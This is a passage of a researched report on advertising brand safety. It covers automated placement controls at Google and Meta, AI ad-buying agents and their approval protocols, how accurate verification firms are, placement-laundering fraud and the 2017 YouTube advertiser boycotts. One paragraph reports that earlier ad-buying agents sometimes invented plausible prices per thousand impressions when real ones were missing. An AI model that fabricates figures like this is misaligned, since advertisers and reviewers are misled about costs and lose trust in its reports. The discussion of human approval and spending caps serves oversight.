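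The newest campaign types choose the placements as well. In Performance Max, the advertiser gives Google a goal, a budget and creative material, and the software decides where to show the ads across Google's search results, YouTube, and other websites and apps. Google's help page sets out what people can still rule out:

- specific sites, pages, apps, YouTube channels and videos, for the whole account;
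- sensitive themes, such as tragedy and conflict, and pages containing chosen words;
- searches for particular words or brands.

People also choose one of three "inventory types", which set how much sensitive material the ads may appear beside. "Maximum", the default, excludes only what Google considers highly sensitive. "Moderate" excludes strong profanity, dramatized violence and sexually suggestive themes. "Limited" excludes the most, and Google recommends it only for brands with strict requirements because it can reduce reach.

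Apart from that choice of type, every placement control on the page is an exclusion. Performance Max therefore works much like a blocklist, allowing unknown channels unless they are excluded, and an advertiser that changes nothing gets the widest setting. Google says it can't guarantee every related placement will be blocked.

Advantage+, Meta's equivalent, leaves people less to decide. PPC Land reports that the automated audience setting in Advantage+ treats everything the advertiser enters as a suggestion, except location and minimum age, which remain firm limits. Meta had already stopped advertisers from excluding people by detailed interests. *Removal of Detailed Targeting Exclusions* (Alston and Hakobyan, 2025), which announced that change, cites a test in which the median cost per conversion (a sale or other desired action) was 22.6 percent lower without the exclusions.

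Advertisers' control over placements has also narrowed. Meta uses "placement" for a type of space, such as the Facebook feed, Instagram stories or the outside apps in its Audience Network. In October 2025 it introduced a way to spend up to 5 percent of a budget on placements that the advertiser had excluded. Accounts differ on whether advertisers had to opt in. MediaPost's *Meta API Update Finds Alt Uses For Excluded Ad Placements* says that advertisers who buy through their own software had to choose this explicitly. PPC Land says that it was the default for sales and leads campaigns unless the advertiser opted out. It also says that the 5 percent applied to each exclusion separately, so an advertiser that excluded four placements could have up to a fifth of its budget spent on them.

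In August 2026 some advertisers noticed that the control for excluding placements was disappearing from their Meta accounts. Social Media Today reported that Meta was warning advertisers of the removal without giving a date. Meta had made no general announcement, and its help pages still described the control. The suggested substitute lets an advertiser cut its bid for a placement by at most 90 percent, so a £4 bid can become 40p, which will still win sometimes. Advertisers can still block content and publishers across a whole account, but Meta doesn't guarantee that everything that remains will meet their standards.

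Meta argues that automated placements cost less, by 11.7 percent per result in one of its experiments. PPC Land points out that Meta has not published the sample size or the settings of the comparison group. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the harm of appearing beside something embarrassing, which is why many advertisers exclude placements. A bank or a charity may have good reason to object to automation on those grounds, though an advertiser that only wants cheap sales has little.

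Microsoft began accepting lists of up to 10,000 blocked domains in August 2025, and in December Amazon added categories of content that advertisers can exclude. Amazon has also automated more of the buying process. Shields (2026), in *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos*, reported that Amazon launched Full-Funnel Campaigns and gave its Ads Agent a wider role.

### Agents that set up the campaign

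An AI agent is software, now usually built on a large language model, that breaks a goal into steps and uses other programs to carry them out. An advertising agent could read the retailer's brief, search for ad space, propose a budget for each site and enter the settings that an agency trader would have entered. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining agentic AI*, sorts such systems on an OECD scale. At the lowest level, the software recommends and a person decides. At the next, it acts only after approval. Above that, it acts unless a person intervenes, and at the highest level it acts alone. Rijo, who founded PPC Land, places nearly every advertising product so far in the lowest two levels. On X, for example, an agent can create a campaign, but the campaign starts paused.

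Suppliers disagree about whether a person must stay involved. In *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (2026), Rijo reports that the marketing-software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its definition of an agent, while Amazon's guide does not.

Two groups are writing rules for how agents buy. On 15 October 2025, Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), which gives agents a common way to find ad space, buy it, build creatives and manage accounts. Prebid, the organisation behind widely used header-bidding software, has written a program that receives these orders for publishers. According to Prebid's *create_media_buy*, a new order waits if the publisher requires manual approval, if the creatives are missing or unapproved, or if the start date is still to come. Otherwise it becomes active at once,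 so whether a person at the publisher sees the order depends on a setting. In Prebid's *Campaign Lifecycle Tutorial*, the sample publisher has switched on both workflow approval and creative review, and accepts budgets from $500 to $1 million.

IAB Tech Lab's rival set of standards has been called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols, or AAMP, since February 2026. It includes the Agentic Real Time Framework for software inside the auction. Other parts cover negotiation and deals, which happen early enough for a person to step in. Version 2.3, released in July 2026, requires human approval for spending outside value thresholds, according to The Desk (2026). An advertiser can therefore let an agent make small purchases alone and have its staff approve large ones.

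The same release fixed an error that a hurried reviewer could easily have missed. When the real price per thousand impressions was missing, earlier agents sometimes made up one that looked like any other, according to PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices*. Agents now record where each price came from. The release also added a check that an advertiser has approved the companies an agent deals with, but the advertiser has to turn it on.

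Use of these systems is still modest. IBC's *Call my agent* (October 2026) found that the industry was concentrating on experiments and efficiency rather than fully autonomous buying. Version 3.0 of AAMP, which IAB Tech Lab announced in September, is still a draft for public comment.

Agencies say that people will keep the final decision. Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media told an industry panel that no task should be fully autonomous, and described a process in which one agent builds a campaign, a second checks it and a person approves it. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) proposes testing whether a campaign can go live before the person approves it. If it can, he argues, the approval is only a policy. He also recommends that the system ask for approval again when somebody materially changes the campaign, and show the reviewer enough detail to object.

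Brinsa applies the same test to spending. An agent may misunderstand an instruction to stay within budget, but it can't spend past a cap in the system that places the order. Similarly, an agent may overlook the retailer's blocklist if the list exists only in its written brief, whereas a DSP that holds the list checks it before every bid.

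## What can verification firms check, and how accurate are they?

A list of approved sites can't judge single pages, so advertisers pay verification firms, outside companies that classify pages and report where ads ran. Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify are two of the best known. *Guidelines for the Conduct of Ad Verification* (2015), from the trade association IAB, covers five main services: checking a site's content, the reader's location, the ad's position on the page, its separation from competitors' ads, and fraud. Brand safety is part of the content check, which firms can do before the DSP bids or after the bid has won.

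### Before the bid

In a pre-bid filter, the verification firm classifies the page in advance. Its software collects the text and title, then language-processing models and fixed rules give the page a risk level in categories such as violence or alcohol (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026, *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*), and the firm stores these labels. When a reader opens the page, the DSP takes the address from the bid request, looks up the label and declines to bid if the advertiser's settings exclude that label. The look-up is fast enough for the auction because the slower work of reading the page has already been done.

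Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, a help page for Display & Video 360 (the DSP that succeeded Bid Manager), says that when IAS has not yet rated a page, the DSP sends it the address and doesn't bid until IAS returns a label, usually within 24 hours. With this filter on, an extremist page gets no bicycle ad five minutes after it goes up, even if the campaign uses only a blocklist. The filter also keeps the ad off new pages such as the cyclist's diary or a newspaper's breaking story, which may have found most of its readers by the time the label arrives. Another version of the help page lists blocking unrated addresses as a setting, so a trader should check that it is on.

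Some impressions never get a label. IAS calls them "unrateable", and Google says the usual reason is that the seller hides the page's address from buyers. A label can also go out of date if the editor rewrites the story or readers add comments after the firm has read the page.

### After the auction

A post-bid check runs after an ad has won the auction. The ad carries a short program from the verification firm, called a tag, which runs in the reader's browser as the ad loads. The tag collects what information it can about the page and sends it to the firm. A monitoring tag lets the ad appear whatever it finds, while a blocking tag can withhold the ad and leave the space empty or fill it with something harmless. DoubleVerify has sold the two separately, as BrandAssure and BrandShield.

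Blocking keeps the bicycle ad off the page, but the retailer normally still owes the exchange for the space and the verification firm for the check. By the time the tag runs, the DSP has won the auction and committed the retailer to a price, though companies don't settle their bills until after the ads have run, as Kline, Cahn and Barford (2022) explain in *Placement Laundering and the Complexities of Attribution in Online Advertising*.

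According to MarTech's *IAS on the ad industry's brand safety uproar*, IAS flagged 9.5 percent of the American programmatic impressions it measured in the second half of 2016, compared with 4.6 percent of those bought directly from publishers. At the programmatic rate, a retailer that used a blocking tag and no pre-bid filter would lose about 317,000 of its 3.3 million impressions, and £950 of its £10,000. The most common flags were for adult content, offensive language and violence. A retailer willing to tolerate mild cases would lose less.

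### What the firms could see on YouTube

Verification firms run their own code on ordinary websites, but on YouTube they worked from data that Google collected and passed on. The agency groups GroupM and IPG complained in November 2016 that this made measurement indirect and dependent on Google, according to a critic's timeline published by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

In January 2017, DoubleVerify (2017) announced a service for YouTube, available since the previous October, that measured viewability (whether the ad had a chance to be seen) and fraud (whether the viewer was a person). The service did not check whether an ad had run on a video of terrorist propaganda, which advertisers would soon want to know. DoubleVerify added brand safety later, according to Digital TV News' *DoubleVerify adds brand safety and suitability verification for YouTube*.

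Google began to open YouTube to outside verification after The Times published its findings. On 3 April 2017, MediaNews4U's *Google to provide third party brand safety reporting on YouTube* (2017) reported that Google would work with accredited verification firms and connect their technology "shortly". Two days later Google announced a deal with comScore, a measurement company. *Google inks brand safety accord with ComScore to provide third-party measurement* (Shields, 2017) said comScore's tool looks for patterns in text. That method suits articles better than videos, because a video's title may not match what people say in it.

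On 11 April, Integral Ad Science (IAS) was still at the planning stage, saying that it and Google would "seek to develop" a solution together (Integral Ad Science, 2017). Its existing service reported on eight categories of risk, including hate speech and violence but not terrorism. Almost 18 months later, in *New MRC accreditations and partners for Google and YouTube ads measurement*, Pahlavan (2018) wrote that brand-safety checks by DoubleVerify and IAS were in "expanded beta", a trial open to more customers.

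Google's DSP still offers no IAS pre-bid filter for YouTube, only measurement after the campaign has run. Advertisers choose from suppliers approved by Google, which for brand safety are DoubleVerify, IAS and Zefr, according to Google's *YouTube campaigns*. AdExchanger's *YouTube Expands Its Measurement Program With 5 New Partners* reported that OpenSlate, a brand-safety company in YouTube's partner programme since 2017, left after declining to sign a new agreement with Google. A GroupM executive told Digiday that the verification firms' relationships with Google were not always completely independent.

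### What accreditation certifies

The Media Rating Council (MRC) is an American industry body that sets standards for measuring audiences and ads, and has auditors check companies against them. Google's *Building trust and increasing transparency with MRC-accredited measurement* (2017), published the month before the boycotts, reported more than 30 MRC accreditations. None covered brand safety on YouTube, which the council was only beginning to work on in June, according to its *Status Update* (2017). It had accredited DoubleVerify, IAS and a third firm, Moat, for their standard services, but not for the customised versions they used on YouTube.

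The Media Rating Council's ad verification guidelines were too coarse for YouTube. Until September 2018 they covered an ad's surroundings only at broad levels such as the whole site, according to the council's *MRC Releases Supplement to Ad Verification Guidelines* (2018). The supplement added requirements for individual pieces of content, including images, video and audio.

Many accreditations still cover only broad checks of a whole site or app, which the Media Rating Council (MRC) calls "property level". DoubleVerify's June 2025 accreditation includes a property-level entry (Media Rating Council, 2025). PPC Land's *MRC restricts property level ad verification from brand safety claims* reported that the council moved that October to stop firms from presenting such checks as brand safety. The council also asked firms with real content-level tools to submit them voluntarily for audit.

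Outside firms have been slow to gain accreditation for judging YouTube videos. The Media Rating Council said, in a statement reproduced in Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, that it had not accredited any third party for brand safety on Google "in any form". In January 2026 it accredited Zefr's labels for English-language in-stream videos on YouTube, but not for Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos (Media Rating Council, 2026).

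The Media Rating Council accredited Google's own controls in 2021. Google's *YouTube achieves MRC brand safety milestone* announced that this "confirms the effectiveness" of its systems. The Media Rating Council (2026) made a narrower claim in its renewal letter of 28 May 2026, writing that accreditation indicates compliance with the council's standards and with the procedures Google had described in its answers and manuals. An advertiser can take accreditation as good evidence that Google classifies videos and counts mistakes the way it says it does, but not as a guarantee about a particular campaign.

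### Google's 99 percent

Google has used the figure of 99 percent for several different measurements. In 2018 Pahlavan reported "99 percent success rates" from tests that June with DoubleVerify and IAS. Wolinsky (2023), in *5 ways marketers can protect their brands*, claimed 99 percent effectiveness across several formats, including live streams and Shorts, citing Google's internal data. The MRC's accreditation at the time covered neither live streams nor Shorts. The MRC added Shorts in 2026 but still excludes live streams.

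The accredited version is a calculation that Google describes in its help pages:

error rate = impressions on unsafe videos / all impressions

Five days a week, Google randomly samples 1,000 of all ad impressions on YouTube. Trained reviewers watch the video behind each one and judge whether it met a minimum safety standard that an advertisers' alliance drew up. Google then averages the latest 60 days of samples, or 60,000 impressions, and reports that under 1 percent were on unsafe videos. Because the sample is random and people judge it, this is better evidence than a count of complaints.

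Google gives a margin of error of 5 to 10 percent of the measured rate, with 95 percent confidence. For a random sample of 60,000 impressions, the usual formula gives a margin that small only if the rate is at least about 0.64 percent. If Google used that formula, the true rate is probably not far below 1 percent. At an average rate just under 1 percent, the retailer's 3.3 million YouTube impressions could include up to 33,000 on unsafe videos.

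The rate also can't show how much unsafe material the filters catch, because Google doesn't publish the share of impressions that would fall on unsafe videos without them. If that share were 2 percent, a final rate of 1 percent would mean the filters stopped half of those impressions. If it were 10 percent, the same final rate would mean they stopped nine in ten.

Reviewers can't examine a video that was deleted or made private after the ad ran. Google considers the effect insignificant, but people who upload extremist material may well have more reason than most uploaders to delete their videos.

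### Three firms, the same articles

For websites, the best evidence on accuracy comes from comparing firms' ratings with each other. Most ratings pass between companies' servers, out of public view, but some publishers load them into their own pages to help their ad servers choose ads. Smith and colleagues loaded 4,352 articles from 51 English-language news sites that do this and found ratings from DoubleVerify, IAS or Oracle on 3,219 of them. Forty-four percent of these articles had an unsafe rating from at least one firm.

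IAS rated 54 percent of its articles unsafe, DoubleVerify 35 percent and Oracle 22 percent. Those shares aren't a fair comparison, since each firm had rated a different set of articles, and IAS had 29 categories of risk against DoubleVerify's 17 and Oracle's 10. The researchers therefore turned to the 672 articles that more than one firm had rated:

| Firms compared | Articles | Conflicting labels | Krippendorff's alpha |
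|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14% | 0.53 |
| Oracle and IAS | 329 | 30% | 0.42 |
| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 42% | 0.35 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. IAS and DoubleVerify gave conflicting labels to 37.2 percent of articles. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would conflict on about 46 percent, so alpha is 1 − 37.2/46, or 0.19. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

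The disagreement between Oracle and IAS also implies a minimum error rate. They conflicted on 30 percent of the articles. If each article had one correct label, at least one firm was wrong on each of these, so at least one of the two must have mislabelled 15 percent or more of all the articles.

A firm could reply that there is no single correct label, because one advertiser minds a crime report and another doesn't. IAS doesn't normally give an overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any category, which makes IAS look strict. But the firms also disagreed when the researchers compared only matching categories. The labels conflicted in 231 of the 369 comparisons where at least one firm had flagged an article. For hate speech, IAS and Oracle conflicted in 27 of 31 cases. The researchers' test was lenient, because it counted two firms as agreeing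 if both flagged an article, even when one called the risk low and the other high.

Some labels were plainly wrong. IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update high risk for drugs, and one about plans for an Arizona highway medium risk for adult content. DoubleVerify did not apply its death and injury flag to an article that reported 9 people dead and 2,750 injured. IAS also contradicted itself. Of the 46 articles it flagged under either "Drugs" or "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", it rated 44 safe under the other category.

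The study has no correct answers from human reviewers to compare the firms against, so it can't show which firm is best. It covers professional news sites, where the hard cases are reports about violence. A firm that rates those reports inconsistently might still be good at spotting sites that promote violence, which the study didn't test.

### Pages that pass as other pages

Both kinds of check can fail before classification starts if the firm has the wrong page. In 2017 the advertising industry introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a publisher lists the exchanges and account numbers that may sell its space. A companion file, sellers.json, lets an exchange say who owns each account. A DSP can compare a bid request with both files before bidding.

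One account number can cover many sites, however. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) gives the example of a respectable sports site that lets a fake-news site use its account in return for a share of the revenue. An SSP can also put unrelated publishers under one account. The trade calls this "dark pooling". Because the account number is genuine, the basic checks succeed even if the exchange has never examined the second site. The bid request may also name a different site in the pool from the one showing the ad.

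The researchers took 669 misinformation sites from earlier lists and checked them against fact-checkers' ratings. By loading the sites and inspecting the ad traffic, they confirmed 297 shared accounts across 38 exchanges. They then visited every site ten times and collected 4,246 ads from 2,068 brands. As a rough test, they counted a brand as reputable if its website was among the world's thousand most popular. Fifty-five brands qualified, including Microsoft, Nike and Verizon. More than half of the sites in a dark pool carried a reputable brand's ad, compared with fewer than a third of the others. The pools may not explain the whole gap, since a site with more visitors may find it easier both to join a pool and to attract big brands.

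Vekaria and colleagues wrote to all 55 brands, and 11 replied. Eight said they had not known about the placements and had not intended them. Four already used a brand-safety service. One brand wrote that the site was neither in the logs from its DSP nor flagged by IAS, so its staff could have read every report without finding the placement. Eleven replies are too few to show how often this happens, and the 44 brands that didn't reply may include some that didn't mind the placements.

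A tag runs on the real page but often can't read it. The ad usually sits inside a frame, a page within the page, and often inside several. For security, browsers stop code in an inner frame from reading an outer page that belongs to another company. Kline and colleagues, who worked at or with comScore, explain that the tag often has to rely on an address passed along by intermediaries instead. In one day's sample of five billion ads, about a third were recorded as coming from an ad server rather than a publisher.

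Fraudsters exploit this by making a poor page pass for a better one, which Kline and colleagues call placement laundering. They do it because a prestigious placement might sell for $10 per thousand impressions and a poor one for a cent. One scheme, active in January 2016, interfered with the browser functions that tags use to report an address, and affected between one and five million impressions a day. Another showed ads on pornographic sites while the records named sites about home repair and gardening, so an advertiser checking those records would have seen nothing objectionable.

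To find such schemes, the researchers used monitoring software that two million people had agreed to install on their computers. They looked for single servers that appeared to host at least 20 unrelated major publishers, which is very unlikely in legitimate traffic. In data from March 2018 they identified five schemes. They estimated that one, known as Hyphbot, produced about 250,000 impressions a day, or about one in 4,000 of the roughly one billion ads comScore was measuring daily. The researchers counted only schemes they could tie to known malware, so the true total must be higher.

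### Adalytics and the verification firms

Adalytics, a research company founded by Krzysztof Franaszek, has published the most disputed evidence. Its 2024 report *“AI” brand safety technology* showed well-known brands' ads on pages with titles such as "Decapitation", where code from both IAS and DoubleVerify appeared to run before each auction. IAS had rated such pages safe, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*, which explains that a page's source code reveals IAS's ratings but not DoubleVerify's. Digiday's *AI Briefing* reported that both firms attacked the report's method. Such examples show that the tools can miss obvious cases, but not how often they do.

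Adalytics uncovered a more serious failure, in which advertisers that used accredited verification technology unwittingly paid for ads on a website known to host child sexual abuse material. A U.S. Senate letter to the MRC described this failure and included questions about the council's standards, which require firms seeking accreditation to check the legality of sources.

On 28 March 2025 Adalytics reported that for at least five years ad companies had served brands' ads to bots, automated programs that visit web pages, in data centres. Some of these bots openly identified themselves as bots. Many of the ads appeared to use the pre-bid bot filters that DoubleVerify and IAS sell. For instance, code in some of the US Navy's ads referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance.

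DoubleVerify's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) rebutted the report in January, before it came out. After publication, DoubleVerify said the report wrongly suggested that advertisers pay for such impressions and that pre-bid filters don't work, according to Adgully's *DoubleVerify slams Adalytics report, Calls claims "Inaccurate" on GIVT billing*. The MRC also criticised Adalytics' method. According to MediaPost's summary of the MRC's analysis, Adalytics looked for bots when ads were served, whereas the industry standard is to filter them out afterwards.

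This may settle who paid for the ads, at least where the refunds were complete. AdExchanger's *Adalytics* noted that it was unclear whether the affected advertisers had been billed for the bot impressions, but three people on the buying side said that they pay the verification firms for pre-bid filtering either way. Refunds also work much better for bot impressions, where no one saw the ad, than for brand safety. A refund does little for a charity whose ad people have already seen beside a terrorist video.

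DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in federal court in Maryland, alleging that it knowingly made false statements to drive customers away, according to EMARKETER. A judge has ruled that the defamation and false advertising claims can go ahead, without deciding whether Adalytics's report was wrong.

### No random sample

None of these researchers could sample at random from all the placements advertisers bought. Vekaria and colleagues started from misinformation sites, so their results show how likely such a site is to carry a famous brand's ad, not how likely a famous brand's ad is to land on such a site. A brand with a billion impressions a year would count as one of the 55 whether a hundred or a million of them were on those sites. IAS's rates describe the campaigns of its own customers, who may be more careful than other advertisers. Google can sample at random, but only on its own platform.

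Even a random sample would have to be very large to catch the placements that cause scandals. In April 2017 Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that the videos its top advertisers had flagged made up less than a thousandth of a percent, or one in 100,000, of those advertisers' impressions. That figure covers only the videos somebody had noticed. If it were the true rate, Google's 60,000 reviewed impressions would contain fewer than one such placement on average. A reviewer would have to check a million impressions to expect to find ten, which would take about 1,400 hours at five seconds per impression.

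A platform or a large DSP could afford that. But a DSP's log holds the address the seller supplied, so a reviewer who opened it might see a gardening site when the ad had run on a pornographic one. comScore's monitoring software avoided this by recording traffic on people's own computers, but it covered only desktop machines and only people willing to let a measurement company track their browsing.

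## What happened in the 2017 boycotts?

Newspaper reporters discovered the ad placements that led to the 2017 boycotts by opening extremist videos and websites and noting which ads appeared. The Times of London published its findings in February and March. In the second half of March, companies in Britain and then the United States stopped buying some or all of their advertising from Google. Most had returned to YouTube by December, but the British government stayed away until September 2020.

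### The Times's first report

On 9 February 2017 The Times (2017) published the first results, in an article by Alexi Mostrous, its head of investigations. An ad for the Mercedes-Benz E-Class appeared a few seconds into *Beautiful Nasheed*, a YouTube video that combined a song praising jihad with a picture of the Isis flag. An ad for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, ran on a video for the neo-Nazi group Combat 18 that showed an armed man in front of a burning swastika. Sony's ads ran on an antisemitic video, and ads for the retailer Argos ran on sexually explicit ones.

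Some of the ads ran on ordinary websites. Ads for the supermarket Waitrose and the V&A museum appeared on the site of the far-right group Britain First. Ads for John Lewis, Disney and Dropbox ran on a site hosting lectures by a preacher whom Britain had barred from the country. Two years earlier, another newspaper investigation had found ads for British brands on forums about rape and incest. It had also found an ad for the Royal Ascot horse races on a site about sex with animals, probably because the word "horse" appeared there often.

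Somebody else opening *Beautiful Nasheed* might have seen a different ad or none. cool.co, the blog of a firm that manages ads for publishers, argued that the Guardian's ad on the Britain First video, which The Times found in March, was probably retargeting the Guardian's own readers, including the Times employee who opened the video. A firm in that business has an interest in defending the system, but the explanation is plausible. The Times proved that these ads ran beside extremist material without the brands' knowledge, but it could not show how often because its reporters weren't taking a sample.

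Google took down some of the videos and said it would review the rest. Mercedes-Benz asked its agencies to check their blocklists. Several companies, including Mercedes-Benz and Thomson Reuters, suspended some of their digital advertising while they investigated, according to The Drum's *Havas Group UK halts YouTube and Google display ads* (2017). Advertisers did not withdraw in large numbers for another five weeks.

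### Taxpayers' ads

British MPs were already pressing Google about extremist videos, and on 14 March one of its vice-presidents met parliamentary officials to explain what the company was doing, according to AdExchanger's *J&J Is The Latest Brand To Yank Its Google Ad Spend*. Three days later The Times reported that taxpayers were paying for some of the ads appearing alongside extremist content. The examples in City AM's *Government pulls YouTube ads after investigation into taxpayers funding extremism* included a Metropolitan Police ad on a website linked to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, and a BBC ad on the YouTube page of Wagdi Ghoneim, an Egyptian preacher whom Britain had barred in 2009 for glorifying terrorism.

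The Guardian withdrew its ads on Thursday 16 March, according to AdExchanger's *Google Gets Brexited As Havas UK, Gov and The Guardian Yank Ads*. The next day, the British government's Cabinet Office announced a "temporary restriction" on its YouTube advertising. In a statement reproduced by Ponsford, it said Google was responsible for meeting the government's standards and summoned the company to explain how it would do so. A spokesman for the prime minister, Theresa May, said the government wanted to know that Google had the technical expertise to keep government ads out of the wrong places, according to Fortune's *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017).

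The same day, Yvette Cooper, the MP who chaired Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, wrote to Google to complain that a banned group, National Action, still had videos on YouTube. She also asked whether Google would refund the government and other advertisers.

The largest withdrawal that Friday came from the agency Havas UK, the British arm of a French advertising group. It paused its clients' spending on YouTube and the Google Display Network, the outside websites where Google places ads. Havas UK had 240 British clients and spent about £175 million a year on digital advertising, of which about £35 million went to Google, according to The Algemeiner's *Major Global Ad Agency Pulls UK Clients From Google Websites* (2017). Havas UK's chief executive, Paul Frampton, cited a "duty of care" to clients. The agency said Google couldn't guarantee that videos and pages were classified quickly enough,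 or with the right filters.

Google's UK managing director responded in a blog post, *Improving our brand safety controls* (Harris, 2017). He wrote that ads ran in breach of the company's rules "in a very small percentage of cases" and that Google had prevented ads from running on 300 million videos the year before. He also announced a review that would give brands more control.

### The apology and the count of 250

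Matt Brittin, who ran Google's business in Europe, apologised on Monday 20 March at Advertising Week Europe, an industry conference in London. He told journalists beforehand that the advertisers he had spoken to were talking about "a handful of impressions and pennies not pounds of spend", according to Business Insider's *Google Europe boss says YouTube brand safety issue affects 'pennies not pounds'*. Google also had to go back to the government that week with a timetable for its changes.

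Brittin said that Google didn't plan to employ people to search for extremist videos. Its staff would review a video only after a user or software had flagged it, Mostrous (2017) reported the next morning in the Times article *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content*. Brittin added that Google reviewed 98 percent of flagged content within 24 hours. The Times had tested this by flagging six virulently antisemitic videos. Google removed none of them within a day, and took down four only after the newspaper contacted it again. Six videos are too few to establish a failure rate, and a reviewer might have seen them and left them up, but the four later removals suggest that the first review was wrong or never happened.

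Mostrous also wrote that more than 250 companies had suspended advertising with Google. AdExchanger reported that many of them were clients of the agency Havas, so the number overstates how many companies made the decision themselves. The Times named 18 organisations that had pulled out, and four (the BBC, O2, Royal Mail and Domino's) were with Havas. Adding the other 14 to Havas's 240 clients gives 254. The newspaper didn't explain its count, but if it counted this way, Havas's decision accounts for about 95 percent of the total.

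Some companies changed their position quickly. On Monday, Tesco, Vodafone and Barclays were only reviewing their policies, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). The Times reported on Tuesday that Tesco had pulled its ads, while Sky, British Airways, Intercontinental Hotels, Microsoft and EY were investigating but still advertising.

### The American advertisers

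On 21 March Google announced tighter rules on hateful content and new controls for advertisers. The next day Sainsbury's, the BBC, Toyota, Volkswagen and Havas said the announcement had not changed their decisions, according to the Bangkok Post, and the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline joined them.

Large American companies pulled ads on the same Wednesday. AT&T and Verizon, the country's two biggest wireless carriers, were also its fourth- and third-largest advertisers. AT&T removed its ads from Google's "non-search platforms" until Google could ensure that they would not run beside terrorist videos again. Maheshwari and Wakabayashi reported in *AT&T and Johnson & Johnson pull ads from YouTube* that Verizon did not name Google but suspended all its non-search digital advertising after finding ads on "non-sanctioned websites". Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, told them that brands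 wanted to hear there would be no risk, and that Google's promise to try harder was "insufficient".

Accounts of what Johnson & Johnson did conflict. AdExchanger reported that the company had suspended all its Google advertising except search. But the Los Angeles Times (2017) quoted a company statement that it would "pause all YouTube digital advertising globally". Fortune's *Johnson & Johnson Will Also Remove Ads on YouTube* (2017) likewise mentioned only YouTube. The statement is the better evidence, so Johnson & Johnson paused its YouTube advertising worldwide but did not announce a pause on other websites.

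On Friday 24 March, The Wall Street Journal reported finding well-known companies' ads on racist and antisemitic videos. PepsiCo, Walmart and Dish Network told the newspaper that they would stop all their Google ads except search ads, while Starbucks and General Motors would leave YouTube, according to TheWrap's *PepsiCo, Walmart Among Latest Brands to Pull Ads from YouTube*. FX Networks, a television company, stopped all its Google advertising. Walmart called the content "appalling", though a spokeswoman later said the company was confident Google would fix the problem, as Communicate's *General Motors, Walmart, Pepsico and FX Networks also suspend Google ads* reported. Procter & Gamble, the biggest advertiser in the United States, also stopped spending on YouTube that month, according to Star Tribune's *P&G ends its YouTube advertising boycott, but with a catch* (2018).

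The word "boycott" therefore covers several different decisions:

| Advertiser | Announced in March 2017 | What it stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 16th | All advertising through Google | Fortune |
| UK government | 17th | YouTube | Ponsford |
| Havas UK, for its clients | 17th | YouTube and the Google Display Network | The Drum |
| Volkswagen, Toyota | 20th | YouTube | Mostrous |
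| Kraft Heinz Europe | 20th | All activity on Google | Mostrous |
| AT&T | 22nd | Everything on Google except search | Maheshwari and Wakabayashi |
| Verizon | 22nd | All non-search digital ads, with any company | Maheshwari and Wakabayashi |
| Johnson & Johnson | 22nd | YouTube, worldwide | Los Angeles Times |
| Enterprise (car rental) | 22nd | YouTube | Maheshwari and Wakabayashi |
| PepsiCo, Walmart | 24th | Everything on Google except search | Communicate |
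| General Motors | 24th | Targeted ads on YouTube | Los Angeles Times |
| FX Networks | 24th | All Google advertising | TheWrap |
| Procter & Gamble | Date not given | YouTube | Star Tribune |

Most advertisers kept their search ads. These appear beside Google's own results when someone searches for chosen words, so the advertiser isn't paying for space on a stranger's video or website. Search ads also bring in sales that a company would immediately notice losing. AdExchanger repeated a story about a marketer who angrily told Google to switch off all the company's ads, including search, then called back a few hours later to ask for the search ads again.

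The Times had found ads on extremist websites as well as on videos, so advertisers worried about appearing beside extremist content had some reason to leave both YouTube and the display network. AdExchanger, however, thought brands were unfairly treating the two as one problem. The British government's decision to leave only YouTube is harder to explain, since the police ad on the Hezbollah-linked site was one of the examples that had embarrassed it.

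### Separate decisions

Companies withdrew their advertising independently, on different days and on their own terms, whereas campaign groups organised the 2020 boycott of Facebook. Havas came closest to a collective decision when it paused advertising on behalf of 240 clients, but the pause applied only in Britain. Its Australian office told trade reporters that it was auditing placements instead.

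The other big agency groups declined to follow. According to *Media agencies to avoid Google ban* (Hickman, 2017), GroupM, WPP's media-buying arm, ruled out a blanket ban and said only a handful of its clients had asked to leave YouTube and the display network. John Montgomery, its head of brand safety, told AdExchanger that GroupM was talking to clients one at a time because "every one has a separate risk profile". Publicis said that Google had fallen short of its standards and that it was reviewing the relationship.

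Trade bodies didn't lead the withdrawals either. The Association of National Advertisers, which represents big American advertisers, issued a supportive statement on 24 March, after several of its members had already suspended their ads. Its British counterpart, ISBA, suggested that YouTube run no ads on new videos until Google had classified them by hand.

Companies still influenced one another. Fiona Carter, AT&T's chief brand officer, later wrote that "when we walked, other major brands did the same" (Carter, 2019). She was defending AT&T's decision to leave, however, and many British brands had already left. Newspapers added to the pressure by asking each company what it intended to do and publishing the answers. The Times's list of organisations "still advertising" made it awkward for a company to stay without explaining itself.

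Some advertisers, including Unilever, stayed. Keith Weed, Unilever's marketing chief, said it was "better to stand by a partner and work through a problem than walk away", according to the trade site Marketing Dive. He also wondered how the companies that had left could ever return, since nobody could guarantee complete safety.

### What the extremists earned

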